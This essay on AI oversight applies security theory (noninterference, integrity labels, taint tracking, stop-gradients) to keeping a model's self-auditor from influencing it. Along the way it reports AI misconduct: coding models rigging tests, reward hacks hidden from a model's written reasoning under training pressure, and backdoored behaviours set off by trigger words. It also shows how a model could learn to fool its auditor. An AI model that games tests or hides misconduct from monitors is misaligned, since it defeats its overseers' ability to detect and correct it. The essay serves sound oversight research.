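# One-Way Information Flow Between a Model and Its Self-Auditor

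## What a self-auditor is and why its influence matters

A self-auditor is a component that judges an AI model's conduct while sharing the model's weights or reading its internal activations. Developers build self-auditors because a model's answer can hide how the model arrived at it. For instance, a coding model that has rigged its tests produces code that passes them. An auditor with access to the model's internals has more evidence than someone who reads only the output. But this connection also gives the auditor ways to change the model, and a model that has changed in response to its auditor may have learned only to satisfy the auditor.

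The model under audit is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever produces the answers or actions. *One-way flow* means that information may pass from the policy to the auditor, but nothing the auditor computes may change the policy. Whether anyone can guarantee this depends on a few details of how language models compute and learn.

### How a language model computes and learns

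A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Software then picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model does this computation, and they stay the same while it answers. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the computation produces, and they change with the input.

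Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Every token carries a long list of activations, and each layer adds its result to that list instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the list is h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ, where h₀ is the token's initial list and each Δ is one layer's contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this running sum as a shared communication channel between the model's components. An auditor that only reads the sum leaves the policy's computation unchanged, while one that adds to it can affect every later layer.

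Information moves between tokens through *attention*. For each token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, then mixes in their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a *key-value cache* and reuses them. The cache serves as a memory of the conversation in the model's internal format, and anything in it can affect every later token.

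Training changes the weights. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an output is, and its *gradient* gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The software finds the gradient by working backwards through the computation, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces a response, a grader gives it a score called the *reward*, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the answer, which the grader may or may not see.

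Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The adapted model multiplies by W + BA instead of the original large matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. Switching the adapter off removes BA and restores the original model.

### Three kinds of self-auditor

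A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the policy's activations as input. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by a fixed list of learned numbers, averages the results over the text, and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. The policy has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The best performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini. Those probes judge users' requests, not Gemini's replies, but a probe that judges replies can be built the same way.

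A *self-report* is a second output that the policy writes about its first. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents the best-known version, in which a grader rewards the report for honesty alone. The policy and auditor share all their weights, and because the report follows the answer in the same conversation, they can also share the key-value cache.

The remaining kind is a *switchable adapter*. In *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the adapter is off while the policy writes its answer and on while the combined model reviews it. Adapters can also report on a model's general habits instead of a single answer. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes one adapter trained across many models, each with a known implanted behaviour, to make a new model state what it had learned.

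### The case for sharing and the case for separation

Designers share weights or activations mainly to get information that doesn't appear in the model's written output. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested how much it helps if the model that reads the activations is also the one that produced them. They took activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and trained several models to describe the kind of text that produces a given activation pattern. They scored each description by how well it predicted where the pattern would appear, where 100 is a perfect correlation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on its own activations. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another developer, scored 21.1, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6.

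There is a simpler explanation for this than self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes such advantages to architecture: a model already computes in its own internal format, while any other model needs a translation first. Some of Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. The 70-billion-weight model's score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when they gave it a trained translation layer. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release from the target's own family, scored 49.3 without special help. An auditor therefore seems to need weights close to the policy's, though not necessarily identical to them.

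It is also unclear how often internal access works better than careful reading of the text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on models' access to their own states mixed. In one experiment it covers, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on probes for sabotage and deception, also describes mixed results from direct comparisons between probes and monitors that see only text. The case for sharing is reasonable, but it rests on results from particular tasks.

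One reason to separate the auditor from the policy is to keep the policy useful. A good auditor is suspicious and tediously thorough, and few users want an assistant like that. If developers train those habits into the weights that produce the answers, the answers may get worse. The lay summary of *Split Personality Training* presents the adapter as a solution because developers can make it as self-critical as they like "without any risk that the main model becomes less capable".

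The other worry is that the policy could learn to hide misconduct from the auditor. If the auditor's verdict feeds into the policy's reward, training favours whatever produces a clean verdict, whether that is good conduct or concealment. Google saw something close to this in a small training run outside its production models, where the training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of the model's reward hacks (shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended) that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Neither a probe nor an adapter was trained in this case, but a policy could learn to avoid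 those in the same way.

### The forbidden direction and three routes along it

Both worries concern information flowing from the auditor to the policy. Information must still flow from the policy to the auditor, or there would be nothing to audit. If the flow is one-way, replacing the auditor with a dummy that passes everything changes neither the policy's answers nor its weights at the end of training. In computer security this condition is called *noninterference*, which means that changing one party's inputs or actions doesn't affect what another party does or sees.

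An auditor can break the condition through gradients. Training it means computing a loss on its verdicts and backpropagating through everything that contributed to them. If that includes the policy's layers, and the software updates those layers, the policy changes even though nobody meant to train it. With a combined loss L = L(policy) + λL(auditor) over shared weights, the auditor's influence is the term λ∇L(auditor) in every step. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by collecting activations first and training only the probe's own parameters on them. This isn't possible with a self-report, because any update that improves the report changes the weights that also produce the answers.

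An auditor can influence the policy without any training if the two share internal state. When the auditor writes a review, the cache stores the keys and values of its tokens. If the conversation continues from that cache, the policy's next answer draws on the review through attention. Deleting the review from the visible transcript does not prevent this if the software keeps the cache entries. The influence can't outlast the conversation, but during it the policy may have access to exactly what the auditor objected to.

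An auditor's verdict becomes training feedback if it affects the policy's later training, even if the two share no memory and no gradient passes through the auditor. The verdict might serve as a reward, determine which transcripts go into the next round of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), or lead an engineer to stop a run and start again with different settings. OpenAI partly blocks this feedback for confessions by never counting the reward for a confession towards the reward for the answer. But both rewards train the same weights, so gradients from the confession reward can still change how the model answers.

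### Influence, independence and accuracy

One-way flow guarantees only that the auditor does not influence the policy. The auditor may still depend on the policy, and its verdicts may be wrong.

One-way flow cannot make the auditor independent of the policy, because it allows the policy's dispositions and mistakes to affect the auditor's judgement. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter. Models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated whether the patches were correct. When a model saw its patch in a user's message in a fresh conversation, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. When the model rated the patch in the same turn in which it had written it, the AUROC fell to 0.89. In another test, with code that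 followed malicious instructions planted in the files, a model was five times more likely to approve the code when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

The same weights produced the ratings under both conditions, so shared weights alone do not explain the drop. The drop came from having the model judge the work as a continuation of doing it, which is how a self-report normally works. Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. The model had already finished the patch when it gave the rating, so the auditor was biased even though influence flowed only one way, from the work to the rating.

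An auditor can also be independent of the model without the information flow being one-way. If a grader has separate weights but its scores serve as the policy's reward, those scores affect the policy at every update.

An auditor's accuracy is separate from its influence on the model. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model to have seven different hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a rare trigger word, and asked reporting adapters to name them. The earlier design, from *Introspection Adapters*, named some behaviours almost every time and others never. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports described behaviours that the model did not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter, which they trained separately for each model under audit, identified all seven and made false reports about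 half as often. Both designs leave the audited model's weights frozen, so neither can change the model it describes, and the researchers could not use that shared property to tell which was more accurate.

Probes have a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so they had to design new kinds of probe. Even the improved probes did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts until one got through.

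## Noninterference, defined for a policy and its auditor

Swapping the auditor for a dummy and checking that the policy stays the same is an informal version of noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference as a condition on how a secure computer behaves, regardless of the mechanism that enforces it. Its main early application was to military computers, where the actions of users with high clearance must not affect what users with lower clearance see.

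### Deleting one party's actions

Goguen and Meseguer treat a computer as a machine that starts in a fixed state and moves to a new one each time a user issues a command. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if, for every possible history of commands, the second group sees the same outputs after the full history is run as it does after the machine is rerun from the start without the first group's commands.

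Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the deletion as a function called purge. Slightly simplified, and with the auditor as the party to delete, the condition is:

out(run(w)) = out(run(purge(w))) for every history w

Here run(w) is the state the machine reaches after the history w, and purge(w) is w without the auditor's actions. In the original setting, out is what the protected user sees. For a policy, the natural counterpart is its next answer or action. Suppose a user asks a question, the policy answers, the auditor writes a review, and the user asks a second question. Purging this history removes only the review. If the policy's second answer differs between the full history and the purged one, the auditor has interfered.

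Later work usually compares two runs directly. Kozyri, Chong and Myers (2022), in *Expressing Information Flow Properties*, a survey of the field, state the condition for a system with public and secret inputs: whenever two runs agree on the public inputs, they must also agree on the public outputs. For an auditor, let x stand for everything that reaches the policy from elsewhere, a for everything the auditor does, and F(x, a) for what the policy produces. Then the condition is:

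F(x, a) = F(x, a′) for all x, a and a′

In a deterministic system, this is equivalent to the deletion form as long as "no auditor" is a possible value of a. Setting a′ to "no auditor" gives the deletion form. Conversely, if the runs with a and a′ both match the run without an auditor, they match each other.

### Labels, and why this is a question of integrity

Noninterference does not specify how to build a system that satisfies it. One method is to label everything in the system and restrict the flows between labels. Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* gave such labels a mathematical structure. Every file or variable belongs to a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. Anything a program computes from data in classes A and B belongs to class A ⊕ B, the lowest class that both may flow into. The classes then form a *lattice*,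 an ordering in which any two classes have such a least upper bound.

If the policy has security class P and the auditor has class A, one-way flow means that information may flow from P to A (P → A) but not from A to P. A score that the auditor computes from the policy's activations and the auditor's own weights has class P ⊕ A = A, so it may not flow back to the policy.

Denning's flow relation must be transitive. If engineers are allowed to both read verdicts and change the policy, then A → E and E → P imply A → P. Since P → A also holds, and Denning treats two classes that can flow into each other as one class, the policy and auditor are no longer separate. Developers who want engineers to act on verdicts need a deliberate exception, which security researchers call declassification.

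Denning also showed that information can flow through a step the program never executes. If b starts out nonzero and the program runs "if a = 0, set b to 0", anyone who looks at b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the program left b unchanged. Similarly, if software regenerates an answer whenever the verdict is "fail", an answer it keeps also depends on the verdict.

Much of this work concerned secrecy. Protecting a policy from its auditor is a matter of *integrity*, for which Biba proposed rules in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Biba's report counts a system as having integrity if it reliably keeps to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. In the strictest version of the rules, every subject (an active program) and every object (a store of data) has an integrity level:

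- A subject s may read an object o only if level(s) ≤ level(o).
- A subject s may modify an object o only if level(o) ≤ level(s).
- A subject s may invoke another subject s′ only if level(s′) ≤ level(s).

The policy is assigned a high level and the auditor a low one. "Low" marks the side that must not exert influence, not the quality of the auditor. The auditor may read the policy's activations, but it may not write to the policy's weights or cache or order the policy to try again. The policy may not read the auditor's review. These rules also block indirect influence. If a subject reads one object and modifies a second, the rules require level(second) ≤ level(subject) ≤ level(first), so information passed through a chain of such steps can never end at a higher level than it started.

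A secrecy rule could block the same flow by treating the verdict as something the policy must not learn, and the report describes strict integrity as the "dual" of the secrecy rules. But integrity fails when the auditor changes the policy, even if the policy learns nothing about the verdict and secrecy therefore holds. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, points out that a program cannot leak a secret without reading it but can introduce bad data without reading any.

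For example, an auditor could add the same numbers to the policy's activations on every prompt, whatever it finds. These numbers would carry no information about its verdicts, but they could change every answer. Comparing a "pass" run with a "fail" run would not detect this effect, because both runs contain it. The two-run form therefore has to include a run with no auditor.

### Four scopes

A claim of noninterference also has to specify the period it covers. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, lecture notes on the 1982 paper, lists the implicit assumption that the machine's starting state contains nothing sensitive. A language model can easily break the equivalent assumption. If developers trained the auditor into the shared weights last month, deleting everything the auditor does today won't remove the influence of that training.

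The narrowest useful scope is one response. For weights θ and a prompt x, the answer y must be the same whatever the auditor does while the policy is writing it:

y(θ, x, a) = y(θ, x, a′)

A probe that only reads activations satisfies this. An auditor that adds to the activations or cuts the response short does not.

Over a conversation, the same must hold at every turn t, given the same user messages x₁ to xₜ:

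yₜ(θ, x₁…xₜ, a) = yₜ(θ, x₁…xₜ, a′) for every t

An adapter that reviews each answer only after the policy has finished writing it can satisfy the one-response condition but fail this one if its review stays in the cache. Because the formula holds the user's messages fixed, it does not account for the possibility that a user who sees the verdict may write a different next message.

For one training update, let U be the update rule and D the batch of training data. The weights after the update must not depend on the auditor:

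U(θ, D, a) = U(θ, D, a′)

Here θ must also include anything else the training software carries from step to step, such as running averages of past gradients. Under plain gradient descent on a combined loss, the condition holds only if the auditor's gradient term is zero for every weight the policy uses. OpenAI's confessions can meet the conversational conditions if the software discards each confession after the model writes it, but they fail this condition because their reward trains the shared weights.

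The widest scope is the whole course of development. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, Θ the final weights, and e everything else that shapes the process, including the data sources, the random seeds and the rules by which engineers make decisions:

Θ(θ₀, e, a) = Θ(θ₀, e, a′)

The formula holds the engineers' rules fixed but lets their decisions vary, because a decision to drop data or restart a run may depend on a verdict.

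Every update can satisfy the training condition while development as a whole violates noninterference. Suppose the policy has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training example d moves it halfway towards d. This update rule has no term for the auditor. Training on 2 and then 4 moves the weight to 1 and then to 2.5. If the auditor flags the second example and the developers drop it, the weight stays at 1. The update rule is the same in both cases, but the auditor has affected the final weight by changing the training data.

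A full claim of one-way flow needs both the development condition and the conversational one. An auditor that starts work only after training cannot affect the final weights, but it can still affect the answers.

### Random sampling

The formulas so far assume that the same inputs always produce the same answer. Language models usually choose each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so two answers can differ even when the auditor does nothing. One solution is to require that every possible answer keep the same probability:

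Pr(y | θ, x, a) = Pr(y | θ, x, a′) for every y

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general version of this condition under the name probabilistic noninterference. The other solution is to fix the random numbers r that the software uses to choose tokens, which it usually generates from a starting number called a *seed*:

y(θ, x, r, a) = y(θ, x, r, a′) for every r

The seed version is stricter. If the auditor doesn't affect how the software draws r, then equal answers for every r imply equal probabilities, but the reverse is false. Suppose the policy answers yes or no by tossing a fair coin, and a "fail" verdict swaps the two answers. "Yes" still comes up half the time, though every answer changes. If the policy can look up the toss at a later turn, it can compare the toss with its answer and work out the verdict. The condition therefore has to cover the joint probability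 of all the answers in a conversation and any state the policy keeps, because equal probabilities for each answer on its own are too weak.

The seed version can also raise false alarms. If the auditor draws from the same random number generator as the policy, it takes numbers the policy would otherwise have used. The policy's later answers may then all change, even though their probabilities stay the same. Giving the auditor its own generator removes the problem.

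Some definitions for unpredictable systems compare only which outputs are possible and ignore how probable they are. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) describes a system that satisfies one such definition but is plainly insecure, because it prints either a secret or a random string. Language models would satisfy such a definition almost automatically, because every token has some probability at every step unless the software cuts off unlikely ones. Every text therefore remains possible whatever the auditor does.

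### Why one log is not enough

Some security rules apply to one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider give the example "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". One log of a network write after a file read is enough to prove a violation. They call such a rule a *trace property*, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. Under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. Noninterference therefore belongs to a wider class that they named *hyperproperties*, conditions on the whole set of runs a system can produce.

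Kozyri and colleagues illustrate this with a social network whose user Alice does not want her coworkers to learn which groups she has joined. Alice joins a group called Broccoli Fans, and her coworkers see advertisements for broccoli. They might have seen the same advertisements anyway, so this run alone does not prove a leak. Evidence of a leak requires comparing it with another run in which Alice does not join and the advertisements do not appear. Similarly, a log in which a "fail" verdict precedes a cautious answer does not show that the verdict influenced the policy, which might have been cautious without it.

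With a fixed seed, two finite runs refute noninterference if they have the same inputs and random numbers but different answers. Conditions that two finite runs can refute are called *2-safety* hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking one is equivalent to checking an ordinary trace property of two copies of the system side by side. For an auditor, that property is that the two copies never give different answers when only the auditor differs. Paired-run testing can prove that this holds only if it covers every case. Under the equal-probability version, even a disagreement proves little, because chance alone could produce it, and a tester needs many runs to estimate the probabilities.

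A proof about the system's design can establish what logs cannot. Rushby presents a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which reduces noninterference to conditions on single steps. First, group together all states that look the same to the policy. Then show that:

- states in the same group lead to the same policy output;
- the same action, starting from two states in one group, leads to two states that again share a group;
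- an action by the auditor never moves the system out of its current group.

The auditor's actions then do not affect any output, by induction on the length of the history. For a language model, the state would have to include the weights, the cache and the random number generator. An auditor that leaves its review in the policy's cache violates the last condition unless the policy can never use those entries.

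Such a proof covers only the system it describes, so a proof about a design document that leaves choices open may not hold for the software. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a specification that lets a program output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the specification meets a policy that considers only possible outputs. A program that always outputs the secret bit correctly implements the specification but violates the policy. Two-run conditions that require identical outputs avoid this problem, because removing some of a system's possible runs cannot create a disagreement between those that remain.

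### Constant, unused and self-cancelling auditors

Replacing an auditor that always says "pass" with a dummy that passes everything changes nothing, so this test can't reveal whether the auditor influences the policy. If the word "pass" appears in the conversation, it can still affect the policy's later answers, and only a comparison with no auditor at all would show this.

Whether the system satisfies noninterference also depends on which auditors a covers. Suppose the verdict feeds into the policy's reward, and the current auditor always returns "pass". This adds the same amount to the reward for every response, and many training methods subtract the average reward, which cancels the constant. With such a method, the current auditor has no effect on the policy, but a later version that sometimes returns "fail" would. The system therefore satisfies noninterference if a covers only the current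 auditor and its absence, but violates it if a covers every auditor that developers might install. A claim about a design needs the broader range, while the narrower one is enough for a claim about a particular training run.

An auditor's actions include its own training, so it can affect the policy even if nobody ever acts on its verdicts. If that training changes weights that the policy uses, it violates the condition for a training update, even if the auditor never gives a verdict outside training. If it changes only separate weights that are switched off whenever the policy runs, deleting the auditor makes no difference to the policy. The deletion test gives the right result in both cases only if it removes the auditor's training as well as its verdicts.

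The remaining case is an auditor whose effects cancel on average. Suppose a policy refuses 10% of coding questions and 30% of medical ones without the auditor, and 30% and 10% with it. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the overall refusal rate is 20% either way, so a benchmark that reports only the average would show no change. Noninterference still fails, because the condition must hold for each prompt.

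Effects that average out in the weights may still change average behaviour. Suppose an auditor changes a weight from 1 to either 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The average weight is still 1, but if the policy's output is the square of the weight, the average output rises from 1 to 1.01.

### McLean's objection and the replies to it

McLean's objection is that statistical definitions of information flow can confuse correlation with causal influence. McLean first considers a definition in which L stands for the data to protect from influence (here, the policy's side) and H for the data that must not influence it (the auditor's side):

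p(Lₜ | Hₜ₋₁, Lₜ₋₁) = p(Lₜ | Lₜ₋₁)

In words, once the policy's previous state is known, the auditor's previous state should not help to predict what the policy does next.

McLean's counterexample is a system with an "audit first" rule. It writes all data to an audit file before the user's file, so that a crash cannot erase the evidence. The audit file then predicts the user's file perfectly, so the system violates the formula. But the audit file did not cause the later entry, since both came from the same earlier input. McLean suggests conditioning on the complete history of both sides instead of only the previous state. If the history includes the earlier input, the audit file adds no information and the false alarm disappears. McLean leaves open whether this works in more complicated cases.

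The original definition has the opposite weakness and can miss real influence, because it protects only inputs. McLean describes a system that turns an ordinary input into a secret cryptographic key. The system could broadcast the key to everyone without violating noninterference, because it has no secret input to delete. This matters for self-auditors because a probe computes its verdict entirely from the policy's activations and may have no other input. If an analyst models the probe as a fixed part of the machine, purging the history removes nothing, and the system passes the test even if it sends every verdict directly to the policy.

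McLean's remedy is to treat programs as inputs. If the auditor's code and weights are inputs, a second run can replace or remove them, and an effect of the verdict on the policy can then appear as a difference between runs. The two-run formula already allows this if *a* includes the auditor's program as well as its verdicts.

In a later reply, *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) shows that noninterference is equivalent to a standard notion of causality due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On Pearl's account, X causes Y if intervening from outside to change X, while leaving the rest of the mechanism alone, changes Y. The paper also criticises McLean for relying only on the order of events for causal knowledge.

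An intervention can distinguish two versions of the audit-first system that look identical in normal operation. Suppose a tester overwrites an entry in the audit file just before the system writes to the user's file. If the software only performs the two writes in a fixed order, the user's file stays the same, so the audit file has no influence on it. If the software checks the audit file before the second write, the altered entry may block that write, so the audit file does influence the user's file.

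The two-run definition therefore holds despite McLean's objection when a tester deliberately sets the auditor's part and keeps everything else fixed. The objection still applies to anyone who infers influence from ordinary operating records because, for example, a difficult prompt can produce both a "fail" verdict and a cautious next answer without either causing the other.

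## Taint tracking through weights and gradients

Comparing two runs can show that an auditor changed a policy, but not how. Taint tracking traces the influence step by step. An analyst marks certain values, such as the auditor's verdicts, and a tool passes the mark on to everything the program computes from them. Security engineers use the method mainly to catch attacks on ordinary software, but the same rules apply to a training step because it is also a program.

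### Sources, sinks and propagation

A *source* is a place where marked data enters a program, and a *sink* is a place where its arrival matters. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley) calls a value tainted if its computation depends on data from a source. A taint-tracking tool needs rules for how taint enters the program, how each operation passes it on, and when to check for it.

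Their basic example is a program that reads a number from the user, doubles it to get x, adds 5 to get y, and then jumps to instruction number y. The user's number is the source. The usual rule for arithmetic is that a result is tainted if any operand is, so x and y are both tainted. The jump is the sink, and the tool halts the program there because otherwise an attacker could choose which instruction runs next.

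Such rules can fail in two ways. *Overtainting* marks a value that does not depend on the source. For example, the arithmetic rule taints the result of subtracting a tainted number from itself, even though the result is always zero. *Undertainting* misses a real dependence. If a program uses the input to pick a row in a table and jumps to the address stored there, the address is marked clean even though the user chose it. A rule that taints anything fetched from a tainted position catches this case but can cause false alarms. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the network tool tcpdump legitimately uses the first byte of each packet to choose a printing routine, so the stricter rule would raise an alarm on almost every run.

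The table lookup has a close counterpart in training. If verdicts determine which examples the software loads next, the selection is tainted even if every example is clean.

### Implicit flows and static checks

A flow is *explicit* when a program computes one value from another. It is *implicit* when a value affects which steps the program runs, as in Denning's example of an assignment that never happens. Schwartz and colleagues give a program that reads x, sets y to 1 only if x is 1, and then always sets z to 42, so y depends on x but z does not.

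*Dynamic* taint tracking watches the program as it runs. It cannot separate y from z in this example, because a run takes only one branch and y and z differ in what would have happened on the other. *Static* analysis examines the program's code, including branches that a particular run would skip. It overtaints more, since some of the paths it considers may never occur.

*SPA* (2026), a security design for AI agents, catches implicit flows by labeling the program's current position. Inside a branch that begins "if the verdict is fail", the position depends on the verdict, so every step in the branch gets the verdict's label. The checker examines an agent's whole plan this way and rejects any action whose label breaks the rules. A similar check on a training script would reject a line that updates the policy's weights inside such a branch.

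The timing of a check also matters. Schwartz and colleagues describe attack detectors that flag a corrupted address only when the program jumps to it, by which time the program may already have changed files or sent data. In training, the natural place for the check is just before the optimiser (the software that applies the update) writes to the policy's weights, since a check at deployment would come after every tainted update.

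### A training step with one shared weight

The smallest useful example has three weights. A shared weight w = 1 multiplies the input x = 1 to give an activation h = wx = 1. Two *heads*, which are final layers that turn shared activations into particular outputs, then use h. The policy head p = 1 produces the answer, whose target is 1. The audit head q = 2 produces a suspicion score, whose target is 0. Each loss is half the squared error:

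policy loss = ½(ph − 1)² = ½(1 − 1)² = 0

audit loss = ½(qh − 0)² = ½(2 − 0)² = 2

The audit target and the audit loss are the sources of taint, and the policy's weights w and p are the sinks. The audit head belongs to the auditor, so it is tainted from the start. The forward pass does not violate one-way flow. It computes the activation and the answer only from clean values, and the suspicion score, though tainted, is on the auditor's side, where taint is allowed.

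The trouble comes when the software computes gradients. Under joint training it adds the two losses and works backwards through both heads. The policy loss contributes nothing to the gradient on w, because the answer is already correct. The audit loss contributes:

(qh − 0) × q × x = 2 × 2 × 1 = 4

With a learning rate of 0.1, w falls from 1 to 0.6 and the audit head from 2 to 1.8. The change in w also lowers the policy's answer from 1 to 0.6, although the policy had nothing left to learn. The step is still an improvement by joint training's measure, because the combined loss drops from 2 to about 0.66.

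Taint records whether a value depends on a source, not how strongly. If the audit target had been 2, the suspicion score would have matched it and w would have stayed at 1. But w would still be tainted, because a different target would have changed it.

Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients*, see these yes-or-no labels as the basic limitation of taint tracking. If a program computes 8a + b/8, taint tracking marks the result as tainted by both a and b, although a change in a has 64 times the effect of the same change in b. They instead track gradients, which give the size and direction of each influence and combine across operations by the chain rule. In the worked example, the updated shared weight is 0.6 + 0.2t, where t is the audit target, so raising the target by 1 raises both the new weight and the policy's next answer by 0.2.

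Many operations in ordinary programs, such as branches and whole-number arithmetic, have no gradient. Ryan and colleagues approximate one by trying a few nearby values. On seven real programs, their tool's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed flows, was on average 20% better than that of conventional taint tracking. But a small gradient doesn't prove that the influence is small. If a rule does nothing until the audit loss passes a threshold, the gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold, even though crossing it may have a large effect.

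### What a stop-gradient blocks

A *stop-gradient* lets a value be used in a computation but blocks gradients from flowing back through it. In the software library PyTorch the operation is called detach, and *Gradient Routing* (2024) uses it to control which parts of a network learn from which data. Written as sg, it makes the audit loss:

½(q × sg(h) − 0)²

The value of sg(h) is still 1, so the auditor receives the same activation and the audit loss is still 2. But the software now treats h as a constant, so the audit loss has no gradient with respect to w. Only the audit head changes, to 1.8. The shared weight and the policy's answer both stay at 1 whatever the audit target was, so the update satisfies noninterference for this step.

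The auditor's loss is 1.62 with the stop-gradient, compared with about 0.58 after the joint step, because the joint step also adjusted w to reduce that loss. With the stop-gradient, the auditor can reduce its loss further only by changing the audit head, since it cannot change the activation that the head reads.

A stop-gradient does not block implicit flows. Suppose the policy's target is 2 instead of 1, so that the policy has something to learn. Its own loss would raise w from 1 to 1.1, but the training script skips the whole update whenever the audit loss exceeds 1. The audit loss is 2, so w stays at 1. If the audit target had been 2, the audit loss would have been zero and w would have risen to 1.1. The audit target has therefore determined the shared weight, even though no gradient from the audit loss reached it. Rewards based on verdicts and some couplings inside the optimiser can also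 bypass a stop-gradient.

A stop-gradient is also easy to misplace. Suppose the audit head predicts the activation h, with loss ½(qh − h)². Then h appears twice, as the input to the prediction and as its target, and gradients can reach w through either.

| Where the stop-gradient is | Gradient on w | w after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 0.9 |
| On the target only | 2 | 0.8 |
| On the prediction's input only | −1 | 1.1 |
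| On both | 0 | 1 |

Stopping only the target's gradient makes things worse here, because the two gradients had partly cancelled. This arrangement is common, though. *VCLMU* (2026), a model of how cells respond to interventions, uses a stop-gradient on its prediction target so that the target doesn't move just to match the prediction. That is a sensible goal, but it differs from keeping the predictor's loss out of the shared weights.

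### Networks that learned to predict themselves

An experiment from 2024 shows what the top row of that table does to real networks. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks on ordinary classification tasks and gave them the extra task of predicting their own internal activations. Nobody meant the extra output to judge anything, but it resembles an auditor in the respect that matters here: it reads the network's activations and has its own loss. The combined loss was:

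L = w_c L_c + w_s × (1/n)(â − a)²

Here L_c is the classification loss, a is the list of n activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and w_c and w_s set the weight of each task. The researchers put no stop-gradient on either side of the prediction. They note that both â and a depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the error by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict.

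They trained small networks of four sizes to recognise handwritten digits, with five settings of the self-prediction weight. They also trained a larger standard network to sort small colour photographs into ten categories, and a simple text network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained each variant ten times and compared it with networks that had no self-prediction task.

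They hypothesized that self-prediction would make networks simpler, and they measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a layer with many weights near zero largely ignores some of its inputs. The other was the *real log canonical threshold* (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. They removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring, so the networks compared for a given task and size all had the same structure.

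Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks. The RLCT usually fell further as the researchers gave self-prediction more weight. Accuracy barely changed on the digits, did not improve on the photographs and rose slightly on the film reviews. The exceptions were the two smallest digit networks at the two highest self-prediction weights, which failed to learn the digits properly and whose RLCT values were not meaningful. In most of these networks, the auxiliary loss changed the weights substantially but left accuracy almost the same, so the change would not have been visible from a benchmark score alone.

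The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for its interpretation. A network could satisfy the extra loss without modelling itself in any interesting sense. If it always predicted zero, the loss would reduce to the average squared activation, and training would shrink the activations. This known technique, *activation regularisation*, might produce simpler networks on its own. The published comparison includes no networks trained with a plain activation penalty, so it can't separate the two explanations. The RLCT figures are also estimates from random sampling near the trained weights, and the researchers chose the sampler's settings partly by eye from its loss curves.

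Which explanation is right doesn't matter for one-way flow, because under either, a loss attached to an output that reads activations changed the network that produced them.

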